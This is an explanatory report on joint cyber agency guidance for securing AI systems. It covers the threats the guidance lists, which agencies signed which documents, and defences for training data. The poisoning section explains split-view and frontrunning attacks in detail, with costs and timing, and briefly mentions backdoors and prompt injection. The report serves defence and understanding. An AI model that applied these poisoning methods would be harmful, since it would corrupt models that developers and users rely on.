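# Joint guidance on securing AI systems by the Five Eyes and Asian cyber agencies

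## The joint publications and the threats they list

Since November 2023, the cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States have issued a series of joint documents on how to protect artificial intelligence (AI) systems from attack. The five countries have shared intelligence for decades as the Five Eyes, and agencies from Asia and continental Europe have joined them on several of the documents. Usually one agency leads and the others co-seal the document by adding their names and emblems. All of the documents are advisory and are meant for organisations that build, buy or run AI. The first covered the whole life of an AI system, while the May 2026 document deals only with AI agents, which plan and take actions through software tools.

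### Attacks with AI and attacks on AI

The joint publications deal with attacks on AI systems, not attacks that use AI as a tool. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026), part of the country's signals intelligence agency, describes the second kind, in which attackers routinely use AI models to scout targets automatically and to develop attack tools. The victim of such an attack need not own any AI.

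Introductory material can mix attacks on AI systems with attacks that use AI. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *An introduction to Artificial Intelligence* (2023) lists scams with faked voices and videos of public figures directly below attacks on AI models. *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI and its partners, separates the two more firmly. It acknowledges that AI already makes phishing and malicious code easier to produce, but excludes such uses from its scope. The two kinds of threat overlap in one case, when an attacker takes over a working AI system and uses it for their own ends.

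### Where an attacker can reach an AI system

Nearly all the advice concerns machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from data instead of following rules written by hand. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *An introduction to artificial intelligence* (2025) explains this with a program that recognises objects in photographs. Suppose a museum buys such a program to check pictures of visitors' bags and raise an alarm when it detects a knife. Its developers trained it by collecting many pictures, labelling each one, and letting the program adjust itself until its answers matched the labels.

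The program is probably a neural network. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Convoluted layers* (2025), a glossary of AI terms, describes a neural network as layers of nodes with weighted connections, through which data pass from input to output. The model weights are the numbers on those connections, which training adjusts. Anyone who has the file containing them can run the model.

If the museum wants the model to better fit its own camera and lighting, its contractor can fine-tune it, which means training the finished model a little further on local pictures. In daily use, the model takes a new picture and returns an answer, a step called inference. The camera's software sends the picture through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another. The model behind the API may run on the museum's own server or on a supplier's, and which of the joint publications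 apply depends on that choice.

An attacker can get at this system in five places, the earliest of which is the training data. An attacker who adds pictures of knives labeled "umbrella" teaches the model to let knives through. This is called data poisoning. A subtler version plants a backdoor, so that the model fails only when a chosen sign, such as a certain sticker, is in view. *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency (NSA) led, explains that models learn their decision logic from data, so whoever controls the data also controls the logic.

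A thief who copies the model file gets the product of expensive computing, data collection and engineering without paying for it. An intruder with permission to change the file can alter the weights or hide ordinary malicious code in it that runs when the museum loads the model.

A visitor who can't access the data or the file still controls the input. A pattern on the bag that makes the model overlook the knife would be an adversarial example. If the system is a large language model (a model that reads and writes text, as chatbots do), the attacker can put instructions in the text it reads, which is called prompt injection.

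Each answer also reveals a little about the model. An attacker who sends enough pictures and records the answers may be able to build a working copy of the model or learn something about the pictures used to train it.

The last target is the host, the computer on which everything runs. A stolen administrator password can give an attacker access to the data, the weights and the answers at once. ANSSI and its partners call compromise of the hosting infrastructure a plausible and critical route of attack. This threat is not specific to AI, which is why much of the guidance resembles ordinary advice on securing a server.

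### Who each text is for

The UK National Cyber Security Centre published the first paper in the series, *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in November 2023. The guidelines are mainly for "providers", organisations that develop an AI system, or have one developed, and put it on the market or into service under their own name. The term covers many more organisations than the few that train large models, including contractors who build products on somebody else's model through an API.

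The agencies hold providers responsible for security because users rarely have the visibility or expertise to judge the risks of the systems they use. A provider should therefore fix what it can, make the safest setting the default, and tell its customers which risks remain. The advice covers four stages of a system's life: design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance.

Two months later, the Australian Cyber Security Centre led the publication of *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence*, guidance for organisations on using AI systems securely, whether they host the systems themselves or a third party does. The 15-page document's intended readers include small and large businesses and government agencies, as The New Daily reported in *New guidelines warn of AI data poisoning, attacks and theft* (2024).

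The NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) is for organisations that run AI systems somebody else built. It expands the last two stages of the 2023 guidelines and draws on *Engaging* for its countermeasures. The agencies meant it for systems on an organisation's own premises or in a private cloud, especially where the threat and the value are high, and they expressly exclude organisations that only use AI systems deployed by others. It therefore applies to the museum if the bag model runs on the museum's own server, but if the museum sends the pictures to a supplier's service, *Engaging* applies instead.

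ANSSI's February 2025 text, written for the AI summit in Paris, is also broad. It builds on the 2023 guidelines, gives users, operators and developers a general risk analysis, and separately lists proposals for policy-makers. Each of the other later publications covers one part of AI security.

*AI Data Security*, published in May 2025, extends the guidance in *Deploying* to data. The NSA and its partners describe three risks: the data supply chain (data that come from others), poisoned data, and data drift, in which the data a running model receives gradually stop resembling the data it learned from. They map these risks to six stages in the life of an AI system. Supply chain risk is present in all six, poisoning from data collection onwards, and drift only once the system is in use.

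The agencies name organisations that use AI in their daily operations as the primary readers, including defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure. The contents don't quite suit these readers, because signing training datasets and logging every change to them are jobs for whoever holds the datasets. A museum that bought a finished model can do little about the original training data except ask the supplier to certify that it contains no known compromised data, as the agencies recommend.

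The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) first published the supply chain guidance alone, in October 2025, for large organisations and government. According to MLex's *Seven national cybersecurity agencies revise Australian AI supply-chain risk guidelines* (2026), a joint revision in March 2026 added advice to quarantine and test data before fully adopting it. The revised text, the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, is for organisations that deploy or develop AI, including those that outsource everything except the training data. It divides what these organisations obtain from others into data, models, software, hardware and third-party services. It also refers readers to nearly every earlier text in the series, including ANSSI's.

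Two more publications cover uses of AI where mistakes have direct effects. TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance* dates the principles for AI in operational technology, the computers that control pumps, turbines and other physical equipment, to December 2025. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is for organisations that design, develop, deploy or operate agents. Its advice that organisations should use agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks is the bluntest limit in the series.

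| Publication | Date | Lead agency | Intended reader | Threats named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* | November 2023 | UK National Cyber Security Centre, with CISA | Providers of AI systems | Data poisoning, prompt injection, tampering with models, reconstruction of models and training data |
| *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence* | January 2024 | Australian Cyber Security Centre | Organisations that use AI, on their own or others' computers | Data poisoning, input manipulation, hallucination, privacy and intellectual property, model stealing |
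| *Deploying AI Systems Securely* | April 2024 | NSA | Organisations that run systems built by others | Data poisoning, backdoors, prompt injection, malicious code in models, theft of weights |
| *Building Trust in AI* | February 2025 | ANSSI | Users, operators, developers, policy-makers | Poisoning, extraction, evasion; attacks through hosts, suppliers and connected systems |
| *AI Data Security* | May 2025 | NSA | Organisations that use AI in daily operations | Data supply chain, poisoned data, data drift |
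| *AI and Machine Learning: Supply Chain Risks and Mitigations* | October 2025; joint text March 2026 | Australian Cyber Security Centre | Organisations that deploy or develop AI | Poisoned data and models, exposure of training data, malware in model files, evasion, vulnerable software |
| *Principles for the Secure Integration of AI in Operational Technology* | December 2025 | CISA and the Australian Cyber Security Centre | Operators of industrial control systems | Attacks on, and faults in, AI that affects physical equipment |
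| *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* | May 2026 | Australian Cyber Security Centre | Organisations that design, develop, deploy or operate agents | Excessive privileges, stolen identities, prompt injection, unintended or deceptive behaviour, cascading failures |

The emphasis has shifted over the series. The 2023 guidelines have a section on why AI security is different, though the agencies still wanted the new vulnerabilities considered alongside the standard ones. In the 2026 text on agents, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners tell organisations to handle AI security within their existing cyber security frameworks rather than as a separate discipline, on the grounds that AI systems run on software, hardware and networks like any other system. They concede that security tools for agents have gaps and that the relevant standards are immature, so the existing frameworks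 will not cover everything.

### Five concerns, not all of them attacks

*Engaging* lists threats under five headings: data poisoning, input manipulation, hallucination, privacy and intellectual property, and model stealing. Input manipulation covers both prompt injection and adversarial examples. Model stealing, also called model extraction, means copying a model by studying its answers. Data poisoning, input manipulation and model stealing require an attacker, but hallucination can occur without one, as can privacy and intellectual property problems.

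A generative model, which creates text or images, hallucinates when it produces false statements. It generates what is likely given its training, and a likely sentence can be untrue. *Engaging* gives the example of lawyers whose filing to a New York court cited decisions that a chatbot had made up. Nobody had tampered with the chatbot, and passwords or firewalls would not have prevented the error, but the lawyers could have caught it by looking up the cases. The Australian Cyber Security Centre therefore advises users to check AI-generated results carefully before relying on them.

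The privacy and intellectual property heading covers both attacks and disclosures that involve no attacker. An employee who pastes a confidential contract into a hosted chatbot, for example, has disclosed it to the supplier. An attack occurs if the supplier trains a model on the contract and an outsider later gets the model to reveal it.

The later texts contain a similar mixture of attacks and unintentional problems. The supply chain guidance matches its risks to a catalogue of attacks kept by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It lists no match for low-quality or biased data, noting that this is not an intentional attack. Data drift can also happen without an attack, because the world changes.

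There are still fair reasons to keep faults on a security list. A fault and an attack may look the same from outside, because both produce wrong answers. The NSA and its partners tell operators to watch for drift because it could be a sign of compromise. A fault can also make an attack possible. The guidance on agents describes a hypothetical scenario in which overloaded agents hallucinate results, other agents accept them as true, and one of the agents picks up a malicious tool in the confusion.

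### The French-led grouping

ANSSI and its partners sort attacks specific to AI into three categories. Poisoning changes the training data or the model's parameters (mainly its weights), which alters the response to all inputs or to one specially made input. Extraction recovers confidential data, such as parameters, configuration or training data, after the learning phase. Evasion changes the input so that the system doesn't work as expected.

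ANSSI's list is tidier than the one in *Engaging*, and it leaves out hallucination, which ANSSI mentions only as a reliability problem. Its poisoning category is broader than *data* poisoning because it includes an intruder who edits the weights directly. Its extraction category combines model stealing with the part of *Engaging*'s privacy heading that involves an attacker, so it covers both a copied model and a medical record leaked from the training set. This grouping suits somebody deciding what must stay secret, but it is less suited to choosing a defence, since a limit on queries does nothing against a thief who copies the weight file.

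NIST groups attacks into evasion, poisoning, privacy and abuse. Its example of evasion is a stop sign with added markings that a self-driving car misreads as a speed limit. Evasion and poisoning closely match the terms in the French-led publication, and privacy overlaps with extraction. Abuse covers false information that an attacker plants in a source, such as a web page, for the AI to absorb.

ANSSI has no fourth category of this kind. It puts hostile instructions from outside sources in a separate list of risk scenarios, under the heading of connections between AI and other systems. That list sorts risks by how the system is compromised, whether through the host, a supplier, a connected system, human and organisational failure, or a corrupted training database. Both lists are needed. For instance, malicious code in a downloaded model file may take over the computer without changing the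 model's answers. This is hard to classify as poisoning, extraction or evasion, but it is clearly an attack through a supplier.

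## Which agencies signed which document

Between six and 23 agencies signed each of the eight joint documents. Only the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) signed all eight. The Australian, Canadian and New Zealand cyber security centres and the NSA each signed seven, Singapore signed four, and Japan and South Korea signed three each.

### The lists of names

The three US agencies have separate rows because they don't always sign together. A dash means that the agency did not sign.

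| Agency | Guidelines, Nov 2023 | *Engaging*, Jan 2024 | *Deploying*, Apr 2024 | *Building Trust*, Feb 2025 | *AI Data Security*, May 2025 | Operational technology, Dec 2025 | Supply chain, Mar 2026 | AI agents, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia: Australian Cyber Security Centre | Yes | Lead | Yes | – | Yes | Joint lead | Lead | Lead |
| Canada: Canadian Centre for Cyber Security | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
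| Japan: NISC, later National Cybersecurity Office | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | – | Yes | – |
| Japan: Cabinet Office science secretariat | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| South Korea: National Intelligence Service | Yes | – | – | Yes | – | – | Yes | – |
| Singapore: Cyber Security Agency | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – | – | Yes | – |
| New Zealand: National Cyber Security Centre | Yes | Yes, with CERT NZ | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
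| UK: National Cyber Security Centre | Lead | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| US: CISA | Co-developer | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Joint lead | – | Yes |
| US: NSA | Yes | Yes | Lead | – | Lead | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| US: FBI | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Agencies of other countries | 12 | 4 | 0 | 16, including the lead, ANSSI | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| All agencies | 23 | 15 | 7 | 20 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 6 |
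| Countries | 18 | 11 | 5 | 19 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 5 |

The 2023 guidelines have the most signatories. They came out less than four weeks after the UK hosted the first AI Safety Summit, and the UK's NCSC intended them as a global effort. In its press release, *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security*, the agency mentions that every G7 member took part, along with Chile and Nigeria from the Global South. The list at the end of the release has only 22 names. It omits Poland's Ministry of Digital Affairs, which Claire W includes in *Introducing the guidelines for secure AI*, a blog post from the same day.

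Two months later, 15 agencies from 11 countries signed *Engaging*. According to CISA, the countries were the Five Eyes, Japan, Singapore, Germany, Israel, Norway and Sweden. The total is 15 only if one counts two bodies each for Japan and New Zealand. Singapore evidently counts the same way, since the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) refers to 14 agencies besides the Australian one. South Korea had signed the guidelines but did not sign *Engaging*.

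Since then only the French-led text has had more than nine signatories. Only Five Eyes agencies signed the NSA's two documents, seven for *Deploying* and six for *AI Data Security*. Two documents are too few to infer an NSA policy, especially since the number of agencies on the Australian-led documents has varied so much, from 15 in 2024 to eight and then six in 2026. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) has nine signatories, including Germany's Federal Office for Information Security and the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre, but no Asian agency.

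Japan, South Korea and Singapore have all signed the same document only twice, in November 2023 and March 2026. None of them signed the May 2026 guidance on agents, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote with five other agencies, all from the Five Eyes. A company in South Korea or Japan can still follow that guidance, but it can't show that its own government signed it, which may matter when the company has to justify the cost of a security measure to its board or a customer.

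The French-led text has quite different signatories. ANSSI's *Développer la confiance dans l’IA à travers une approche par les risques* (2025), the French edition of *Building Trust*, names 19 co-signing agencies. Most are European, but South Korea, Singapore and India's computer emergency response team also signed. The Indian team has signed nothing else in the series. Canada and the UK are the only Five Eyes signatories. Australia, Japan, New Zealand and the United States did not sign, and the reason is not public.

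There is also no public reason for Canada's absence from *AI Data Security*. It does not look like a clerical error, because the announcement from the NSA (2025) and Cyber Exchange's *National Cyber Security Centre* give the same list. Canada signed the French-led text three months earlier and the operational technology principles seven months later, so it had not withdrawn from joint work on AI.

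Some evidence suggests that a missing signature does not mean disagreement. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's supply chain guidance refers readers to *AI Data Security* for advice on protecting data. Canada, Japan, South Korea and Singapore all signed that guidance, so they were evidently content to recommend *AI Data Security*, although none of them had signed it. An agency may not have signed a document because it lacked the staff to review a draft in time, had its own publication coming, or was not asked, and outsiders cannot distinguish these reasons from an objection.

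The number of US agencies signing has also fallen. All three signed five of the eight documents, but only the NSA among them signed the supply chain guidance, and the FBI did not sign the guidance on AI agents. The reasons are again not public. The three agencies have different jobs, so it matters somewhat which of them sign.

### What kind of agency signs

In four of the five English-speaking countries, the signatory is the public-facing part of a signals intelligence service, which intercepts and analyses foreign communications. The United States also has such a service, but that service shares cyber security work with two other agencies.

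The Australian Cyber Security Centre is part of the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), which answers to the defence minister. The centre advises governments, companies and households and helps them respond to cyberattacks. The rest of the directorate collects foreign intelligence and carries out cyber operations against targets abroad.

Canada's Cyber Centre is similarly part of the Communications Security Establishment, the country's signals intelligence service, which also answers to the defence minister. The centre helps defend the federal government's networks and advises the public and the operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals.

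The British NCSC is part of GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence service. It publishes security advice for everyone from sole traders to government departments and coordinates the national response to serious attacks.

New Zealand's centre has the same name as the British one, so the joint documents call them NCSC-NZ and NCSC-UK. NCSC-NZ is part of the Government Communications Security Bureau, a signals intelligence service, and helps protect the country's most important organisations. CERT NZ, which took incident reports from businesses and the public, signed *Engaging* as a separate body. It has since merged into NCSC-NZ.

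CISA is a civilian agency of the US Department of Homeland Security, not an intelligence service. It protects the networks of civilian federal departments and helps the private companies that run critical infrastructure.

The NSA is one of the signing agencies. It belongs to the Defense Department and collects signals intelligence, but it also secures military and classified systems, which probably explains why it had military and defence industry readers especially in mind for *AI Data Security*. Its Artificial Intelligence Security Center works on these documents.

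The FBI, part of the Justice Department, is a federal police force and the main domestic intelligence agency. It investigates computer crime and foreign spying inside the United States, so it is the most likely agency to deal with an American victim after an attack.

The Asian signatories are more varied types of agency. South Korea's National Intelligence Service (NIS) is the country's main intelligence service and signs directly rather than through a separate cyber centre. It also publishes its own domestic advice. Asia Business Daily's *NIS and Overseas Cybersecurity Agencies Announce AI Supply Chain Risks* mentions an AI security guidebook from December 2025. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency is a civilian body under the Prime Minister's Office.

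Japan's main signatory changed its name partway through the series. It signed the guidelines and *Engaging* as the National Center of Incident Readiness and Strategy for Cybersecurity (NISC), which coordinated cyber security across ministries from within the Cabinet Secretariat. In July 2025 the government reorganised it into the National Cybersecurity Office (NCO). It signed the supply chain guidance under that name, so a search of the lists for "NISC" will miss Japan's latest signature. The second Japanese body, the Cabinet Office's Secretariat of Science, Technology and Innovation Policy, signed the first two documents and none since. It makes research policy and has no intelligence role.

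The Australian Signals Directorate's *New guidance for engaging with artificial intelligence* (2024) describes *Engaging* as "co-sealed with the international intelligence community". This description is somewhat imprecise, because the co-sealers included CISA, Singapore's civilian agency and a Japanese science office. It would be more accurate for the guidance on agents, where CISA is the only one of the six signatories outside an intelligence service.

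Through their intelligence connection, these agencies may well know of attacks that no victim has made public. But they can rarely publish how they know, so readers sometimes have to take a warning on trust or look for outside research that supports it.

### How co-sealing works

The partners comment on the lead agency's draft before they add their names. The public usually sees only the finished text, but an Australian-only version of the supply chain guidance came out first.

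The Australian Cyber Security Centre released the first version on 16 October 2025. Asia Business Daily reports that ASD was concerned about growing risks in complicated AI supply chains, such as hidden backdoors, so it prepared recommendations and asked South Korea's NIS to take part. On 5 March 2026, the Australians published a revised version that named seven co-sealing agencies.

The revision came with a short document headed "Co-seal changes", in which the Australian Cyber Security Centre lists the sections that it and its partners clarified, expanded or added. The revision has several new sections but largely keeps the original structure, and the Centre describes it as better aligned with international best practice.

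The log does not include the agency responsible for each change. The new section on assessing supply chains refers readers to a Canadian guide on the same subject. Canada may have suggested this reference, but the Australian drafters could just as easily have known about the guide already. The published record does not show whether Singapore, for example, rewrote whole paragraphs or simply agreed to them.

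The title pages don't settle who wrote what either. According to the NSA, all seven agencies "authored" *Deploying*. In the operational technology principles, CISA credits itself and the Australian centre as co-authors, says they worked "in collaboration with" the other seven, and then calls all nine the "authoring agencies". For the 2023 guidelines, the NCSC uses the phrase "endorse and co-seal", which suggests a lighter role for most of the signatories. It is unclear how much each of the 23 wrote, but that many agencies are unlikely to have drafted the text line by line.

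Some contributors did not sign the documents. The British agency worked with industry experts on the guidelines. ANSSI had help with the Paris text from five French public bodies, including the data protection authority CNIL and the computer science institute Inria. They may have contributed more to the text than some co-signers did.

After publication, each partner announces the document in its own country. New Zealand issued its own edition of the supply chain guidance, with the Australian Cyber Security Centre's list of co-sealers unchanged. Canada posted a short summary with a link to the full text. The NIS presented the guidance to the Korean press as a joint statement, and one of its officials linked it to the service's support for the safe use of AI in Korea. The lead agency reaches readers who would never visit its website, and the partner gets to put its name on finished advice that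 it only had to review.

The Australian centre led the supply chain guidance and Canada joined as a partner, but these roles are easy to confuse. BABL AI's *International Cybersecurity Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on AI and Machine Learning* (2026) wrongly reported that Canada led and that the Australian centre worked alongside it. OODA Loop's *International Cybersecurity Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on AI and Machine Learning* repeated the error in the same words. In its notice *Joint guidance on supply chain risks and mitigations for artificial intelligence*, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security writes that it "has joined" the Australian centre in releasing the guidance. MLex also reported the roles correctly on the day of publication.

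The mistake probably started with the Canadian notice, which begins with Canada's name. BABL AI lists the other partner countries in the same order as that notice, starting with Japan and New Zealand, whereas the Australian list starts with Canada and Singapore. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on the careful adoption of agentic artificial intelligence services* uses the same wording, with Canada joining the Australian centre, so a careless reader could make the same mistake about the guidance on agents.

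A partner's summary can also differ from the original in substance. In the checklist of the French edition of *Building Trust*, ANSSI advises organisations to limit the automated use of AI for critical actions on other systems. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on building trust in artificial intelligence* instead recommends "prohibiting the use of AI systems to automate critical actions". That difference could decide whether a hospital or a water company goes ahead with a project. The foreign partners signed the English edition, so that version shows what they endorsed.

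The co-signers endorsed a fairly modest position. They support an approach based on assessing risks and call for further discussion after the summit. ANSSI adds that the information is provided as is, to inform discussion of AI's risks and opportunities, and that neither it nor the co-signers accept liability for damage from its use. An agency can sign on these terms without promising to enforce the advice or follow it in its own systems.

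The lists also give little information about who will keep a document up to date. Claire W writes that the NCSC and CISA will regularly review the 2023 guidelines, but she does not say that the other 21 signatories will. If the two agencies revise the text, they will presumably have to ask the others to sign again, as the Australians did when they expanded the supply chain guidance.

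## Poisoned training data and how to prove data unchanged

In *Engaging*, the Australian Cyber Security Centre lists several ways to poison data. An attacker can add new data, alter existing data, or plant poisoned data in a source that a developer will use later. Fine-tuning data and feedback can be poisoned in the same ways. For example, if the museum's bag scanner learns from guards' feedback on whether each alarm was right, a guard who keeps marking real knives as false alarms can train it to ignore knives.

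*Engaging* gives the example of Tay, a chatbot with a teenager's personality that Microsoft put on Twitter in March 2016. Tay learned from its conversations with users, and Microsoft shut it down after one day because of its obscene tweets, as Neff and Nagy recount in *Talking to Bots* (2016). According to the news report *Microsoft grounds foul-mouthed teen-speak bot* (2016), the company blamed a malicious campaign to teach the bot bad things.

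Tay is a rather poor example of poisoning, though. IFLScience reported that users had exploited a simpler weakness, which was that Tay had no filter for abuse and would repeat any phrase that followed the words "repeat after me". At least part of the abuse was therefore repeated user input, which Tay hadn't necessarily learned from. An output filter could have caught it, but protecting the training data would not have. The abuse was also obvious within a day, whereas someone who poisons a dataset usually wants the model to seem normal until the poisoning has its intended effect.

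The Centre recommends keeping backups so that a victim can restore an unaffected copy of the training data and retrain the model, though it warns that this can take a lot of resources. Backups help if an intruder changed the data after the victim backed it up, but not if the data was already poisoned when it arrived, because then every backup is poisoned too.

### Buying the website behind a picture

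*AI Data Security* (NSA and partners, 2025) gives much more detail on data that arrive already poisoned. It describes two attacks on datasets collected from the web, split-view poisoning and frontrunning poisoning. Both come from *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), a study by Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues at Google DeepMind, two other companies and ETH Zurich.

Split-view poisoning works because a large image dataset is often just a list of web addresses for pictures, each with a caption. The publisher doesn't copy the pictures, because that would be expensive and could raise privacy and copyright problems. One such list, LAION-5B, has five billion entries, and the pictures would fill several hundred terabytes. Anyone who wants to train a model downloads the list and runs a program that fetches each picture from its address.

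The list stays the same after publication, but the pictures at its addresses can change. The holder of a web domain pays a regular fee to keep it, and when the payments stop, anyone else can take it over. The attacker searches the list for lapsed domains, buys the ones that hold the most pictures for the least money, and puts new pictures at the old addresses. Everyone who downloads the dataset after that gets different pictures from the ones the curator saw, which is where the name comes from. The attacker can't change the captions, but can choose addresses whose captions already suit the purpose.

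The NSA and its partners write that controlling enough of a dataset to poison it effectively often costs roughly $1,000, and sometimes as little as $60, and they give COYO-700M as an example. Both figures are consistent with the 2023 study by Carlini and colleagues, but they measure different things. The $60 is what it cost in 2023 to control 0.01% of the pictures in COYO-700M or LAION-400M for a year, which is about 40,000 pictures in LAION-400M. Carlini and colleagues used 0.01% as a benchmark because earlier research had found it sufficient for an attack.

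The researchers tested the $1,000 attack on their own copy of LAION-400M. They picked captions whose pictures were on domains that somebody could have bought for $1,000 in total, swapped the pictures, and trained an image model on the result. With 1,000 pictures replaced, or 0.00025% of the dataset, the model gave a targeted picture the attacker's chosen label 60% of the time. A second attack made a safety filter flag a chosen picture as indecent more than 90% of the time. So the agencies are right that the attack is cheap, but the $1,000 figure deserves more weight than the $60 one, because an attacker with a particular target needs pictures with the right captions and can't just buy the cheapest domains.

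The attack only affects people who download the pictures after the domain changes hands. To see how many there were, Carlini and colleagues bought six lapsed domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, though they sent back only an error message. They also looked for signs of earlier attacks by searching for domains with both a new owner and new pictures. They found one in a dataset of about three million pictures, which belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements, and none in LAION-400M. That search dates from 2022 and 2023, so it can't rule out later attacks.

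### Editing Wikipedia just before the snapshot

Frontrunning means editing a page just before it is copied into a dataset, which an attacker can do without buying anything. Wikipedia forbids programs from crawling its live pages and publishes a copy of the whole encyclopedia twice a month, so developers train on the copies. Volunteers revert about half of malicious edits within five minutes, which would defeat most attackers who edited at a random time. But if a malicious edit is on the page when Wikipedia's program copies it, the edit stays in that copy permanently, even if a volunteer reverts it a minute later.

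The attacker therefore needs to know when the program will reach a given article, and in 2022 this was fairly easy to predict. English Wikipedia's snapshots began on the 1st and 20th of each month, with live statistics on their progress. Several programs worked in parallel, each going through its share of the articles in order of ID number at a nearly constant speed, and the whole job took almost a day. A program that reached an article nine hours into one snapshot would reach it about nine hours into the next. Most predictions were right to within about 30 minutes.

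According to the NSA and its partners, attackers could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia. Carlini and colleagues estimated this figure from 18 months of edit records because they thought making malicious edits to test it would be unethical. For each article, they calculated the chance that a malicious edit would still be there when the snapshot was taken, before any volunteer reverted it. They counted the chance as zero if the edit would have come too late. They then averaged the chances across all articles. The highest average, at the best timing for an attacker, was 6.5%.

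That number assumes that Wikipedia does nothing else to stop the attacker. The researchers say that limits on editing speed and bans on IP addresses would probably keep anyone from reaching it, a caveat the agencies left out. But the estimate also allows only one attempt per article, and a real attacker could keep trying. Of the 35 Wikipedias in other languages that the researchers examined, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, mainly because a smaller encyclopedia takes less time to copy and its schedule is easier to predict.

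The agencies recommend that Wikipedia either copy its articles in random order or hold each snapshot back long enough for volunteers to review the edits. Carlini and colleagues calculated that a random order spread over 24 hours would protect about 90% of articles from a one-off edit. They also found that volunteers catch 90% of bad edits within a day, so a one-day delay would leave a fifth as much vandalism as a five-minute delay. Only Wikipedia can make these changes, but organisations that use its data can follow the agencies' other advice and use only snapshots that a trusted party has verified.

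### One picture through the chain

The main defence against split-view poisoning is a cryptographic hash, a short, fixed-length string that a program computes from a file. The same file always gives the same string, changing a single pixel gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same string. The NSA and its partners want curators to publish a hash for every item on their lists and users to check it when they download the item.

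Suppose a curator adds a picture of a black umbrella to an image dataset in 2022. The dataset records the picture's address on a small shop's website, the caption "black umbrella", and a hash of the picture that begins with 7c1e. The shop closes in 2024 and stops paying for its domain. An attacker buys the domain and puts a picture of a knife at the same address. In 2026, the contractor who trains the museum's bag scanner downloads the dataset. The download program fetches the picture, computes its hash and gets one that begins with b093. The hashes don't match, so the program discards the picture.

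Without the check, the scanner would have been trained on an image of a knife labelled as an umbrella, and the label would have come from a curator who did nothing wrong.

Published hashes help only if someone checks them. Carlini and colleagues found that two older face datasets had published hashes, but almost none of the popular download programs checked them. After hearing from the researchers, the curators of six large datasets began publishing hashes, including for the English part of LAION-2B. The researchers also added a checking option to the most widely used download program. *AI Data Security* still named LAION-2B as vulnerable two years later. That is fair for users who leave the option off, but the agencies could have mentioned the hashes.

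Hash checks also discard a lot of good data. Websites often resize, crop and recompress their pictures, which changes the hash. Carlini and colleagues had the original files of a 2018 dataset of 3.3 million pictures. By 2023, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. A contractor who followed the agencies' advice to discard every mismatch would have lost 62% of the pictures still available, and as far as anyone knows hardly any of them were malicious. A perceptual hash, which tolerates small changes, would keep more of them. But an attacker can alter a poisoned picture until it passes a perceptual hash, so the researchers don't consider it a real defence.

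The list of hashes also needs protection, because an attacker who can edit it can replace a file's original hash with the hash of a tampered version, which will then pass the check. The agencies therefore recommend digital signatures. The curator signs the original data with a private key, and anyone can use the matching public key to confirm that the signature is genuine and the data hasn't changed since. Anyone who later revises the data signs the revision. The agencies ask for signature standards that should also resist quantum computers, which seems sensible for records that may have to last for decades.

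Signatures show who approved each version, but an insider could still delete an inconvenient one. The provenance ledger, a signed record of all changes that people can add to but not rewrite, is meant to prevent this. If the contractor permanently crops the umbrella picture, the cropped version becomes a new entry with a note of the change, and the original entry stays. Before each training run, the contractor checks the database's certificate. If the check fails, the agencies advise aborting the training and auditing the whole database. They acknowledge that organisations sometimes have to delete old material, which an append-only ledger makes awkward, and recommend such a ledger only "where feasible".

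For a finished model like the museum's, the supplier's certificate covers only *known* compromised data. This is a weak promise because a supplier can make it honestly without ever looking for poisoned data. Ideally, the agencies would like suppliers to describe how they filter their data and to show test results. The museum would learn much more from these than from the certificate. The agencies concede that they can't yet prescribe exact methods for filtering at this scale, and call such filtering "a best-effort endeavor".

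### What a matching hash leaves open

A matching hash proves that a file has not changed since somebody recorded the hash, but the file may have been harmful from the start. In frontrunning, the malicious edit is already in the snapshot when Wikipedia publishes it. If the contractor compares the hash of the downloaded copy with the official one, the two will match. Signatures and ledgers have the same limit, since they would also preserve the poisoned article.

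When the hashes are recorded matters for split-view poisoning too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect. When Carlini and colleagues examined it on the day of its release, 0.1% of its pictures were already on lapsed domains that could be bought for less than $1,000 in total. Recording each hash on the first visit to the page protects these pictures, but if the curator computes all the hashes at the end, an attacker who bought a domain in the meantime gets a valid hash for the poisoned picture.

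The problem is worst for raw web crawls, in which a program collects whatever pages it finds. These crawls are a main source of text for language models. Nobody reviewed the pages at the start, so there is no trusted original to compare them with. A large change to a page isn't necessarily suspicious, because web pages often change completely for ordinary reasons.

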